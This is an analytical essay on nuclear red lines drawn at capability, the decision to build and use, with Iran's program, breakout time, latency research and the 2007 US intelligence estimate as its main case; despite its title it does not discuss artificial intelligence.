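# Red lines on capability, on the decision to build a weapon, and on use: Iran and artificial intelligence

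## What a red line is and the three places it can be drawn

A government can draw a red line for a rival by threatening to respond if the rival becomes able to build a nuclear bomb, orders one built, or uses one. Japan has the ability to build one. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), Levite and Dalton (2026) judge that it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, though they see little public evidence of active plans. South Africa's leaders decided to build nuclear weapons and secretly produced a handful. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but a well-known recent threat against use concerned chemical weapons. President Obama warned Syria's government that he would retaliate if it used them against rebels in its civil war.

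A red line is a stated limit, with a warning that crossing it will bring punishment or a forcible response. A government can draw one at latent capability (the ability to build a weapon that nobody has yet built), at the decision to build the weapon, or at its use.

### The parts of a red line

In *Crossing the Red Line*, Robinson, Diehl and Pack treat red lines as a form of coercive diplomacy, which means threatening force to reach a policy goal. A government names an action and warns its rival of what may follow if the rival takes it. A red line needs four parts to work.

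The trigger is the act or condition that counts as crossing the line. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a chart at the UN General Assembly to mark the stage of uranium enrichment that Iran was not to pass. A trigger can also be a kind of behavior, such as hiding nuclear work.

The threatening government also needs a way to detect when its rival has crossed the line. If nobody can observe the trigger, the rival can cross in secret, and the threatening government can convince itself that a crossing happened when it did not.

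The response can be anything from sanctions to bombing. In 1992 the United States threatened Algeria with sanctions over the secret construction of a heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium. Robinson and colleagues credit that threat with a major role in bringing Algeria into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. The threat mattered because the two countries had substantial economic ties. It would have mattered much less to North Korea, which trades very little, and a country already under heavy sanctions has little to lose from another round. Partly for that reason, threats of force are more common.

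The remaining part is the assurance that a rival that stays behind the line will not be punished anyway. It is easy to overlook because governments often leave it unsaid. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, Pauly (2025) argues that even credible and severe threats fail without this assurance, since a target that expects to suffer either way gains nothing by giving in. Iraq is one of the book's main cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government destroyed its weapons program and admitted inspectors, though it never disclosed everything. Sanctions stayed in place, and Iraqi leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift them. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with or without inspectors, and he chose defiance.

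The steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the assurance less so, a trade-off Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A government that moves bombers into range to show that it is serious also gives its rival reason to think the attack is coming regardless. Pauly cites three counts of how often American threats have worked, ranging from 18 to 31 percent. Weak assurance plausibly explains some of the failures. The book's evidence from four countries (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran) shows the mechanism at work but is not enough to determine what share of the failures it explains.

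Red lines can also be deterrent, forbidding a rival to start something, or compellent, requiring it to stop or undo something, usually by a deadline. Turkey drew a compellent line in 1998 when it demanded that Syria expel the PKK, a Kurdish militant group. Because nuclear programs keep advancing, a line announced when the rival has built nothing may, a few years later and with the same wording, amount to a demand that the rival give up equipment it already owns.

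### Making the material and building the device

A nuclear weapon program has two main strands of technical work, and only one of them looks much like a civilian industry.

That one is making the fissile material, which is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of one isotope, uranium-235. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) gives the usual levels: less than 5 percent for the fuel in power reactors, 20 percent for some research reactors, and about 90 percent for weapons. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material. A hall full of them therefore proves that a country can enrich uranium, but not why it is doing so. Iran has always said its centrifuges were for fuel.

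Weaponization, the other strand, turns the material into a working explosive device. The device has to compress the material quickly and evenly until it forms a supercritical mass, one that can sustain a chain reaction. This takes specialized physics and engineering. Levite and Dalton list converting uranium or plutonium into metal and casting it among the activities with few legitimate peaceful uses. Even these activities are not illegal in themselves, since the NPT does not define what it means to "manufacture" a nuclear weapon.

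The strands can advance at very different speeds. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller (late 2021) put Iran's breakout time, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, at perhaps a month. They thought a weapon that a missile could carry would still take a year or two. They wrote that the weapon-building work would be much harder to detect and stop, because inspectors do not track it. The routine mandate of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, covers only fissile material.

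Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's nuclear agency, described where this had left his country by 2024. He compared a bomb to a car, which needs a chassis, an engine, a steering wheel and a gearbox. Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, he said, but each part served its own purpose. Levite and Dalton add that a usable arsenal needs not only an explosive device but also missiles or aircraft to deliver it, armed forces organized to handle it, and a strategy for the whole enterprise.

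### From latency to a deliverable weapon

Levite and Dalton arrange these pieces on a scale from general technical competence to warheads ready for launch. They describe all the times as rough estimates.

| Position | What the state has | Rough time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity, with no weapons aim | More than two years |
| Hedging | A deliberate but reversible option to build | More than six months |
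| Threshold | A program for fissile material, basic weaponization and means of delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate components for a crude first device, and improvised delivery | Weeks |
| Weapons almost ready | Fissile cores and explosive packages, stored apart | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft | None |

The rows from latency to the threshold cover latent capability. The rows below them cover states that have begun to make the parts of a weapon. Levite and Dalton hold that such a state, like India and Pakistan in the 1990s, has arguably passed the threshold even if it never assembles them. The scale stops at the loaded missile and does not include use.

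The decision to build has no row either. It falls between the threshold and the nearly ready device. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. That figure measures how long the work would take if the leaders gave the order, and doesn't predict whether they will give it.

Centrifuges and stockpiles are physical things that inspectors with access can count and weigh, and a nuclear explosion or a gas attack is a physical event. A decision to build a weapon, however, is made in the minds of a few people, and outsiders have to infer it from what those people say and do. Levite and Dalton give several reasons why the inference goes wrong. Leaders have strong motives to deceive, even in their own formal deliberations if they suspect that foreigners may gain access to them. To avoid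 a backlash, they may decide tacitly. Sometimes the technical work runs ahead of any formal decision. Weaponization is probably the best physical clue to a decision, but it is imperfect because a state can do the basic work just to reach the threshold and then wait there.

Iran shows how far capability can be from a decision to build a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) summarizes past US intelligence assessments as finding that Iran had the capacity to eventually produce nuclear weapons, but had halted its weapons program and had not mastered all the technology. The best known of these assessments is the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint statement by the US intelligence agencies. Physical evidence can also become unavailable. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025, and the state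 of the program has been unclear since.

On Levite and Dalton's scale, capability and intent rise together, but some countries have had much more of one than the other. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, although it had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium to test. The scale also doesn't fit a country like Japan, which is very capable but apparently not interested in a bomb. The time Japan would need to build one puts it near the threshold, while its intent puts it in the top row, with countries more than two years from a bomb.

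Part of the difficulty is that analysts define the same terms differently. Levite and Dalton reserve "latency" for capability that a state accumulates without meaning to create a weapons option. If the state does mean to create one, they call it hedging, and they treat the threshold as the most advanced form of hedging. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, uses "latency" for a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons, whatever its aims, and treats it as a spectrum from uranium mining and a small research reactor up to large enrichment plants, expertise in explosives and suitable missiles. Brewer defines hedging as "latency with intent", a phrase taken from Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran. Brewer says that "threshold" has no agreed definition and uses the word as shorthand for Iran's high level of latency.

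From here on, latency has Brewer's broader meaning, because outside governments can usually see a state's equipment well before they can be sure of its aim. Hedging means deliberately keeping the option to build a weapon without building one. A threshold state is any state that could make a first device within months of deciding to, so Japan counts as one.

### Why the choice of layer matters

The layers matter partly because the response to a crossed line is often preventive action rather than just a diplomatic protest. Preventive action means using force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, before any attack is imminent. A government that does this relies on a forecast, and the earlier it draws its line, the further ahead it has to forecast.

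An early line risks a needless war. Robinson and colleagues note that drawing the line at the production of weapons-usable material means accepting some chance that a state crossing it is not after a weapon. Levite and Dalton list 21 states that explored nuclear weapons without ending up with them, against nine that have them today (counting Israel, which has never officially confirmed it) and four that gave them up. A policy of attacking at the first sign of capability would have started many wars over weapons that were never built. The list somewhat overstates the case for patience, because a number of these states stopped under outside pressure or in return for American protection, and because Iraq and Iran did not simply change their minds. But an attack can also backfire. Levite and Dalton think governments hold off mainly because they fear that even a successful strike would only delay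 the program, and might make the target more determined to complete it.

If a red line is drawn at a late stage, it may be too late to stop a rival that crosses it. If the rival keeps finished components in separate buildings, hours or days from assembly, other governments may not have time to notice the final step, let alone respond. Once the rival has a working weapon, it can threaten to use it against anyone who attacks. A government that waits until the weapon is used is too late to prevent the attack and can only punish it.

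How much a government risks by waiting depends a good deal on how quickly and secretly the other side could turn highly enriched uranium into a bomb, and leaders have disagreed about this. Hymans and Gratias compare President Obama's red line, which ruled out an Iranian nuclear weapon, with Netanyahu's, which ruled out an Iranian nuclear weapons capability. They argue that Netanyahu's position rests on an unstated assumption that a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA sets at 25 kilograms, is practically the same thing as a bomb. If that is right, the gap between capability and weapon nearly disappears, and there is little sense in waiting for a decision that would come too late to act on. If building the device takes many months and leaves traces, Obama's line gives a government time to find out whether the other side means to build one at all.

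## Lines drawn on latent capability

A red line on latent capability can be set at a number that inspectors can check, such as an enrichment level, a weight of enriched uranium or a count of centrifuges. Both governments can then know in advance where the line is, and the one making the threat doesn't have to guess whether its rival's leaders have decided to build a weapon.

A line this early also leaves time to respond, because countries are slow to learn how to make fissile material. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) reports that countries have taken about six years on average to show that they can enrich uranium or reprocess fuel (separate out the plutonium that forms in a reactor), and about ten to produce significant quantities of material. Centrifuges have been harder still. Of the eighteen countries that tried to develop them, seven succeeded, and those seven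 took fifteen years on average to get a large plant. Iran took twenty-one. In that time another government can try sanctions, offers of aid or sabotage, and see whether they work, before it has to consider bombing.

A country can get the bomb faster than the averages suggest. The United States had made little progress on enrichment or reprocessing when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and it had a deliverable bomb less than four years later. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialized country with no enrichment or reprocessing program today might build a bomb in under a year if it made that its top priority.

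Measuring latent capability also depends on knowing where the plants are. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists the enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries built between 1939 and 2012. It includes 241 plants in 31 countries, and 21 of those countries had built at least one in secret. The list can include only plants that have become publicly known, though intelligence agencies can know about others. The United States knew about Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Qom for three years before revealing it in 2009.

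### Breakout time and the stock of June 2025

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It equals the enrichment work remaining divided by the rate at which the state's centrifuges can do that work. Adding centrifuges or stockpiling more partly enriched uranium shortens it.

The enrichment level of that stock matters more than the percentages suggest. Natural uranium has about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Enrichment removes the uranium-238. If a plant could do this without losing any uranium-235, then starting from 1,000 atoms it would have 140 left at 5 percent, roughly the level of reactor fuel. It would have 35 left at 20 percent, about 12 at 60 percent, and about 8 at 90 percent. A state that has reached 60 percent has removed about 988 atoms and has to remove only about 4 more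 to reach 90 percent. Real plants do lose some uranium-235, and counting atoms is only a rough guide to how hard the centrifuges have to work, but most of the effort does go into the low levels, where the product looks most civilian.

That is how Iran's breakout time could become so short. Brewer and Miller estimated that it was perhaps a month in late 2021. By July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said it was probably one or two weeks.

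Analysts usually define "one bomb's worth" as the IAEA's significant quantity, roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The uranium figure includes an allowance for processing losses. Inspectors use the significant quantity as an accounting unit, and a skilled designer might need less.

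The IAEA estimated that on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began its attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At that level, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 come in about 42 kilograms of uranium (25 ÷ 0.60 = 41.7), and 42 kilograms is what the agency counts as enough for one bomb if a state enriches it further. The division is then simple:

440.9 kg ÷ 42 kg per bomb ≈ 10.5 bombs

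So Iran had the uranium for about ten bombs, or slightly fewer after allowing for the uranium-235 that leaves with the waste.

Iran had no bombs. The calculation that it had enough material for ten leaves out weaponization, testing, and making the device small and sturdy enough for a missile. Even Netanyahu, defending the June 2025 attack, said that Iran might have needed "a few months" or "a year" to build a weapon, although breakout time was by then a matter of weeks.

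Breakout time can also make a bomb seem further away than it is. Brewer notes that Iran could have used its 60 percent uranium in a crude device without enriching it further. A government that was waiting for Iran to start producing 90 percent uranium could have missed that route.

One weakness of numerical triggers is that a rival can stay below one number while improving on all the others. A red line at 90 percent enrichment, for example, would not have stopped Iran from improving its centrifuge set-ups while staying at 60 percent. In August 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said that Iran had decided not to go above 60 percent for the time being and was gaining experience with "different machines and different set-ups". Brewer reads this as an admission that Iran was arranging its centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium easier to produce later.

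A red line based on a single number can also cause a false alarm. In January 2023 Iran produced very small amounts of uranium enriched to 84 percent, probably in part because of how it had connected its centrifuges. If a government had promised to bomb Iran for enriching above 80 percent, it would have had to either go to war over a trace of uranium or break its promise. A usable line would need to specify at least a quantity as well as an enrichment level, and probably some limit on centrifuges.

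An advantage of measurable triggers is that a rival can visibly back away from the line. Between January and March 2024, after private warnings from Western officials, Iran diluted a little of its 60 percent stock. This made no difference to its breakout time, but it was the first time Iran had reduced that stock, and outsiders could confirm it.

### Why most of this is legal

The NPT does not define "manufacture," so it is hard to say how far a state can go before it breaks the treaty. A finished bomb would clearly break it. Enriching uranium comes much earlier and has peaceful uses, which the treaty expressly allows. A government could describe a good deal of the work in between as either peaceful or military.

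In *Iran's Nuclear Threshold Challenge*, which preceded their Carnegie study, Dalton and Levite (2024) point out that no formal rule forbids a state to stockpile highly enriched uranium or weapons-grade plutonium, even though doing so makes little commercial sense. A state can keep adding to its stockpile as long as it declares the material and lets the IAEA check it. Work on weapons design or missiles falls outside the agency's mandate.

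The inspection system therefore works best against early cheating. Governments have stronger grounds to punish a state that inspectors catch hiding material than one that accumulates it openly. Dalton and Levite observe that Iran even used inspectors to validate and advertise its progress. In January 2024 the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami, boasted that the country had achieved deterrence "without having to violate any rules and regulations". He overstated Iran's compliance, since the IAEA was still investigating possible undeclared material and sites, and Iran was dragging out the inquiry. But his claim had some merit regarding the enriched uranium itself, and Russia largely agreed.

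A government that draws a red line here threatens force over something the treaty may allow, which makes it harder to win support from other countries. It could try to change the rules instead, but Levite and Dalton consider a ban on threshold status politically, legally and technically infeasible. They would rather have states near the threshold accept stricter transparency obligations. In the 2024 article they also propose clearer norms against weapons-related work and a broader IAEA mandate to look for it. These two changes would shift attention from the material to what a state is doing with it.

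One objection to a red line on capability is that it would wrongly put some countries under threat, and Japan is the standard example. It has plenty of weapons-usable material, and in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could make a crude device within a year. Other estimates run from under six months to two years. But Japan has accepted IAEA inspections and has had a policy against nuclear weapons since 1967.

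The problem predates Japan's plutonium. In June 1958 the CIA concluded that France, Canada and Sweden could build their first nuclear weapons within five years, mainly because they had or could soon get the fissile material. Only France went on to build them.

Fuhrmann and Tkach's list gives a broader idea of how often such a line would be wrong, since only 10 of its 31 countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons. They code 22 of the 31 as having built plants at least partly for military purposes, so at least a dozen countries had a military program but never acquired a bomb. The other nine had only civilian plants. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a country that builds an enrichment plant, but predicting that it will get the bomb would have been wrong about two times in three.

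In practice, governments draw the line for Iran alone so that they don't threaten Japan. This is sensible, but it means that capability isn't the whole trigger. The line also depends on a judgment about what the country wants, the sort of judgment a capability line was supposed to make unnecessary. Dalton and Levite make theirs explicit, writing that as far as the public record shows, Iran has worked on weapons design and on the missiles and command structure to deliver a weapon, while Japan has not.

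### What latency gives its holder

Whether a capability line is worth enforcing depends partly on what a rival gains by crossing it. If being able to build a bomb protects a country almost as well as having one, an enforcer who waits for the bomb will act too late. Attacking such a country may also be dangerous. If that ability mostly brings trouble on the country that has it, rivals have less to fear from it and other countries have less reason to copy it.

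Fuhrmann and Tkach found some evidence that latency protects countries from being targeted in military disputes. They counted a country as latent if it had no nuclear weapons but at least one working enrichment or reprocessing plant, however small. They examined each ordered pair of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, so a possible attack by A on B counted separately from one by B on A. With the other variables in their statistical model held at their averages, A was nearly 40 percent less likely to start a military dispute with B if B was latent. The relationship held when they accounted for whether either country was actively trying to build a bomb.

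They also found that latent countries were 77 percent more likely to start disputes themselves, but that result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for active weapons programs. They rightly called all of these findings preliminary, because countries don't acquire enrichment plants at random. A country that can afford one may also be harder to bully for other reasons, and the model can adjust only for the reasons included in it.

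Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, concluded nearly the opposite, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also measured latency by enrichment and reprocessing plants, but looked at a wider set of outcomes, covering bargaining as well as military conflict. They expected Iran's latency after the 2015 nuclear deal to be more likely to damage its economy and security than to help them.

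The studies may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A country could face fewer military disputes and more sanctions at the same time. Fuhrmann also makes a more basic criticism of both studies, including his own earlier one with Tkach. They test whether latency deters on average, but he thinks it is more useful to ask under what conditions it does. If latency deters for some countries and backfires for others, the average could show either effect. He also doubts that either study can show cause and effect.

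Fuhrmann's own theory starts from the threats a country without a bomb can make. It can threaten to build one if attacked, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation. A Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, made this threat openly in 1977, saying that whether his country would have to start making a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". A country can also threaten to build a bomb and use it later in the same war, or it can leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device ready to use against his troops. Iraq had no such device, although Saddam Hussein had ordered a crash program to build one.

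The weakness of all these threats is that the punishment comes late. An attacker may win the war or destroy the nuclear plants first. It may also care less about punishment that is years away, especially if a different leader will be in office by then. Carrying out the threat also hurts the defender, since building a bomb brings sanctions and isolation. Even making the threat can lead an enemy to attack while there is still time. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants for this reason.

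Fuhrmann derives three conditions for success from these problems. The country needs an enrichment or reprocessing program that its enemies know about, because that shortens the delay and warns them of what it could do. The stakes have to be high enough for its threat to be believable. Finally, it has to show restraint by not already trying to build a bomb. Restraint is essential only for deterrence by proliferation, because a country's enemies gain nothing by leaving it alone if it is going to build the bomb anyway.

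Fuhrmann thinks meeting the conditions improves the odds of success but never guarantees it. A later chapter of the same book, *Reaping Rewards*, tries to better isolate the effects of latency by examining what happens when a country first acquires it. The chapter covers fatal military disputes, international crises, countries' foreign policy preferences and the stationing of American troops. Overall, Fuhrmann takes a position between the two camps, arguing that latency can make a country safer but can go wrong in many ways.

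*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) is about countries that use the threat of building a bomb to get concessions from Washington. Volpe argues that there is a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much, which Brewer summarizes as the ability to produce fissile material. A country with less than that can't make its threat believable, while a country with much more can, but struggles to convince anyone that it will hold back if it gets what it wants.

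Here the assurance problem is reversed, because the rival has to promise restraint. Each advance in its program makes that promise harder to believe. Volpe's argument is about extracting concessions, which is a different task from deterring an attack, but Volpe suggests that the same tension could complicate deterrence too.

### Iran from October 2023 to January 2025

Brewer's case study follows Iran through a crisis that should have favored latent deterrence, from Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 to President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Iran had three ways to discourage an attack on itself: allied armed groups across the region, its missiles and drones, and its ability to build a bomb.

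Brewer argues that Iran met all of Fuhrmann's conditions. It was widely known that Iran could enrich enough uranium for a first bomb within weeks. The stakes were high. American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a bomb. Brewer qualifies this last condition because Iran was doing research that would help it build a bomb.

For about six months, Iran's leaders had reason to think that their position was working. In November 2023 and again in March 2024, the United States declined to censure Iran at the IAEA's Board of Governors and persuaded its European partners to hold back as well. Western diplomats said that Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear program and escalating in the region. The United States was also slow to strike back at Iranian-backed militias. It first responded after 19 attacks on its forces in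 ten days, and the total passed 170 by early February. Eslami said during these months that Iran had already achieved deterrence.

It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from Iran's nuclear program. The Biden administration wanted to prevent a regional war in any case, and Brewer calls it an "easy target" for that reason. The restraint had limits. After a militia killed three American service members in January 2024, the United States struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the militias there stopped their attacks. Israel had shown little restraint from the beginning and was already killing Iranian officers in Syria.

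On April 1, 2024, Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria and killed seven officials of the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Iran answered on April 13 with more than 300 missiles and drones, its first direct attack on Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's reply, its officials began to say openly that it might revise its nuclear doctrine, which they had only implied before. The general in charge of protecting nuclear sites warned that Israeli threats against them could lead to such a revision. In May Kharrazi said the same about a threat to Iran's existence.

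Israel's reply was small. It destroyed air-defense equipment that protected a nuclear site and left the site alone. Iranian officials may well have concluded that their threats had worked.

These threats were red lines too, and Iran drew them badly. One former official said the trigger was any attack on Iranian soil. Others said it was a threat to the regime's survival, and the general included mere threats against nuclear facilities. By early 2025, Brewer notes, Israel had crossed nearly all of these lines except the one about survival, but Iran still hadn't built a bomb.

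Over the summer and autumn of 2024 Iran lost most of its other protection. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in Lebanon, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. Iran fired around 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on October 1 and did little damage. Israel responded on October 26 by wrecking Iran's best air defenses and much of its capacity to make missile fuel. In December the Syrian government, Iran's only state ally, fell.

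Iran's public threats to build a bomb became rare in October, even though an attack on its nuclear sites was probably more likely then than in April. Eslami played down the chance of Iran leaving the NPT, listing the steps that parliament would have to take first. Brewer infers that Iran's leaders had come to see such threats as more likely to provoke an attack than to prevent one.

Iran secretly moved closer to a weapon. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected work on computer modeling, explosives and metallurgy that could be useful for a bomb. American officials said this didn't amount to a decision to build one. But by July, the US intelligence agencies had stopped stating in their regular assessments that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began to look into a cruder weapon that it could finish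 faster.

Brewer considers this work a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025. As Iran's missiles and allies failed, its leaders relied more on being able to build a bomb quickly, but the steps they took to shorten the time needed gave Israel more reason to strike. Israel also had less to fear from striking. It had very good intelligence about the program and could expect to detect a rush for the bomb in time to stop it. It may also have doubted that Iran would carry out its threat, and as far as Brewer can tell, it was right.

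### Setting one case against the statistics

Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. The chronology supports that, but in the same months Iran's allies collapsed, it lost its air defenses, and Israel became far more willing to take risks after October 2023. An Iran with the same uranium and an intact Hezbollah might have gone unharmed. Israel might also have attacked a weakened Iran with a smaller nuclear program, though presumably with less urgency.

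The most useful comparison in the case study is between October 2024, when Israel reportedly considered striking Iran's nuclear program but didn't, and June 2025, when it did. Iran could have built a bomb quickly on both occasions, so fear of an Iranian bomb doesn't easily explain the earlier restraint. Brewer attributes the change to American policy, because President Biden opposed such a strike and President Trump allowed it. That is plausible, but Iran's weapons research had also advanced by June 2025, and Israel was worried about a coming surge in Iranian missile production. It isn't possible to separate the effects of these causes from only two decisions.

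The case also doesn't refute Fuhrmann, whose conditions only raise the odds of deterrence, but it shows that they are not sufficient and suggests that the list is incomplete. Fuhrmann recognizes that deterrence fails when the attacker expects to destroy the program before the bomb is ready, and treats known enrichment plants as a partial remedy because they shorten the wait. Iran's wait for material was about as short as it could be, yet Israel still expected to destroy the program in time. Brewer's account makes the defender's conventional strength and the attacker's intelligence seem at least as important as the length of the wait.

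The disagreement with Fuhrmann and Tkach is smaller than it seems. Their 40 percent figure is an average over many pairs of countries, they count a laboratory as latency, and their data on disputes end in 2000. Iran in 2024 was an extreme case, with a very advanced program and two stronger, hostile powers. Latency could make most countries a little less likely to face a military dispute and still have been disastrous for Iran. Volpe's sweet spot would produce that pattern, but showing that the sweet spot exists would take many more cases near the threshold.

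Cases where latency deterred an attack are also harder to study, because an attack that nobody launched leaves little for a historian to examine. Statistical studies handle this better because they count the peaceful years along with the violent ones, but they can't show why the peaceful years were peaceful. Brewer worked from public statements, press reports and conversations with officials, and admits that Iranian leaders' views are difficult to establish this way. Even so, those sources show that Iran's officials went quiet about the bomb just as the danger to their nuclear sites was growing, which a yearly count of disputes would miss.

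## Lines drawn on the decision to build, and the 2007 Estimate on Iran

A government can also threaten to act only if its rival decides to build a bomb. The rival can enrich uranium, stockpile it and train physicists without crossing this red line, until its leaders order a weapon or its engineers begin weaponization.

This line is attractive because it spares countries that could build a bomb but haven't decided to, such as Japan, and can catch a country that wants a bomb but can't yet make one. Squassoni (2007), in *Understanding the NIE*, gives the example of Libya, whose leaders intended to build a bomb but made no progress until A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a nuclear smuggling network, helped them significantly. The rival can also keep the plants it has already built, which gives it more reason not to cross the line. An order to build a bomb is also much harder to defend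 as peaceful than an enrichment plant, even though the NPT leaves "manufacture" undefined.

The drawback is that outsiders have to find out about the order.

### Looking for an order

Analysts look for a decision in intercepted conversations, in what agents and defectors tell them, and in physical traces of design work.

Conversations and human sources reveal the most about the leaders' intentions, but Squassoni points out that spies have trouble reaching the few people who know the real plans. A government can also use these sources to deceive. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips 2008), a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, collected reports that American analysts had relied on a defector from Iran's Revolutionary Guards and on intercepted calls. An unnamed British official suspected that the Iranians knew who was listening and lied on the phone.

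Physical traces are harder to fake but often have an innocent explanation. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) lists many of them. Iran had developed fast detonators suited to a nuclear device, but such detonators have growing civilian and conventional military uses. It had also asked about buying a high-speed camera, which it said was for conventional work, but never bought one. Satellite images supported reports of a large cylinder at the Parchin military site, matching a chamber for explosive tests that a foreign expert had described in print. Iran said the building reported to hold the cylinder had always stored chemicals. The inspectors' samples didn't support that, but the cylinder was gone by the time the inspectors got inside in 2015.

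Iran also avoided leaving traces of uranium, the most incriminating evidence. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019), which examined Iranian documents that Israel had seized, reports that Iran practiced casting and machining weapon parts mostly in substitutes such as tungsten. Work with substitutes leaves no uranium for inspectors to find when they swab a workshop.

Evidence of weaponization can therefore confirm a weapons program, but its absence means little. According to Squassoni, analysts don't even treat a lack of such evidence as a gap in their intelligence, because it is so difficult to get. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that analysts think a country is as likely as not to be working on a bomb, and that they would notice such work 30 percent of the time. If they look and see nothing, the chance that the work is going on becomes:

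(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41

Suppose intelligence agencies think there is a 50 percent chance that a rival has decided to build a weapon, and they would notice the resulting work about 30 percent of the time. If they find no sign of it, the chance falls only to 41 percent. If they would notice the work 90 percent of the time, finding no sign of it lowers the chance to about 9 percent. A government with a red line on the decision to build needs sources as good as those in the second case before a lack of evidence can reassure it much.

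### The judgments of 2005 and 2007

In May 2005 the US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons despite its treaty obligations and international pressure, but added that Iran was not immovable. They changed their view in a new Estimate in November 2007. Its published summary, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), opens with the judgment, also made with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in autumn 2003.

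The agencies judged how likely something was separately from their confidence in that judgment, which reflects how good they think their grounds are. They could therefore say, with moderate confidence, that something was very unlikely. High confidence usually means that the information is high-quality or that the question allows a solid answer, though the judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary.

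| Judgment in November 2007 | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Until autumn 2003, Iranian military bodies worked on nuclear weapons under government direction | High |
| Iran halted its weapons program in autumn 2003, mainly in response to international scrutiny and pressure | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
| Iran was at least keeping the option to develop nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |
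| Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran could have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by late 2009 at the earliest, but this was very unlikely | Moderate |
| Iran would probably reach that point between 2010 and 2015 | Moderate |
| Iran had the capacity to build nuclear weapons eventually, if it decided to | High |
| Whether Iran intended to develop nuclear weapons at the time | The agencies did not know |

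The agencies had high confidence in their judgment about 2003 and moderate confidence in their judgment about mid-2007. They offered no judgment on what Iran intended at the time of writing, which a government enforcing a line on the decision to build would need to know. They also could not say whether Iran would maintain the halt indefinitely, or whether it had already set a deadline or a condition for restarting.

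Because of gaps in the intelligence, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates these estimates, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran was unlikely to have enough uranium for a weapon before 2013, and all the agencies accepted that it might take until after 2015.

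These dates were close to the old ones. In 2005 the agencies had thought that Iran was unlikely to make a weapon before the early to middle 2010s, and that it could have the material by the end of the 2000s if it sped up. The main change was in how the agencies read Iran's intentions. That change was smaller than it looked, because the 2005 judgment was about what Iran wanted and the 2007 one was mainly about what it was doing, and Iran could suspend work on a bomb that it still wanted. The agencies did conclude from the halt that Iran was less determined than they had judged since 2005, but they also thought it would be difficult to persuade its leaders to give up the bomb for good. They wrote that only a political decision by Iran would plausibly keep it from eventually building one, and that Iran could reverse such a decision.

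### The footnote

A footnote to the first sentence defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization, and secret work on converting and enriching uranium. The definition excluded the conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian.

This definition treated similar centrifuges differently depending on whether Iran had declared them. Iran had built its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Iran later declared the site, so by 2007 work there fell outside the definition.

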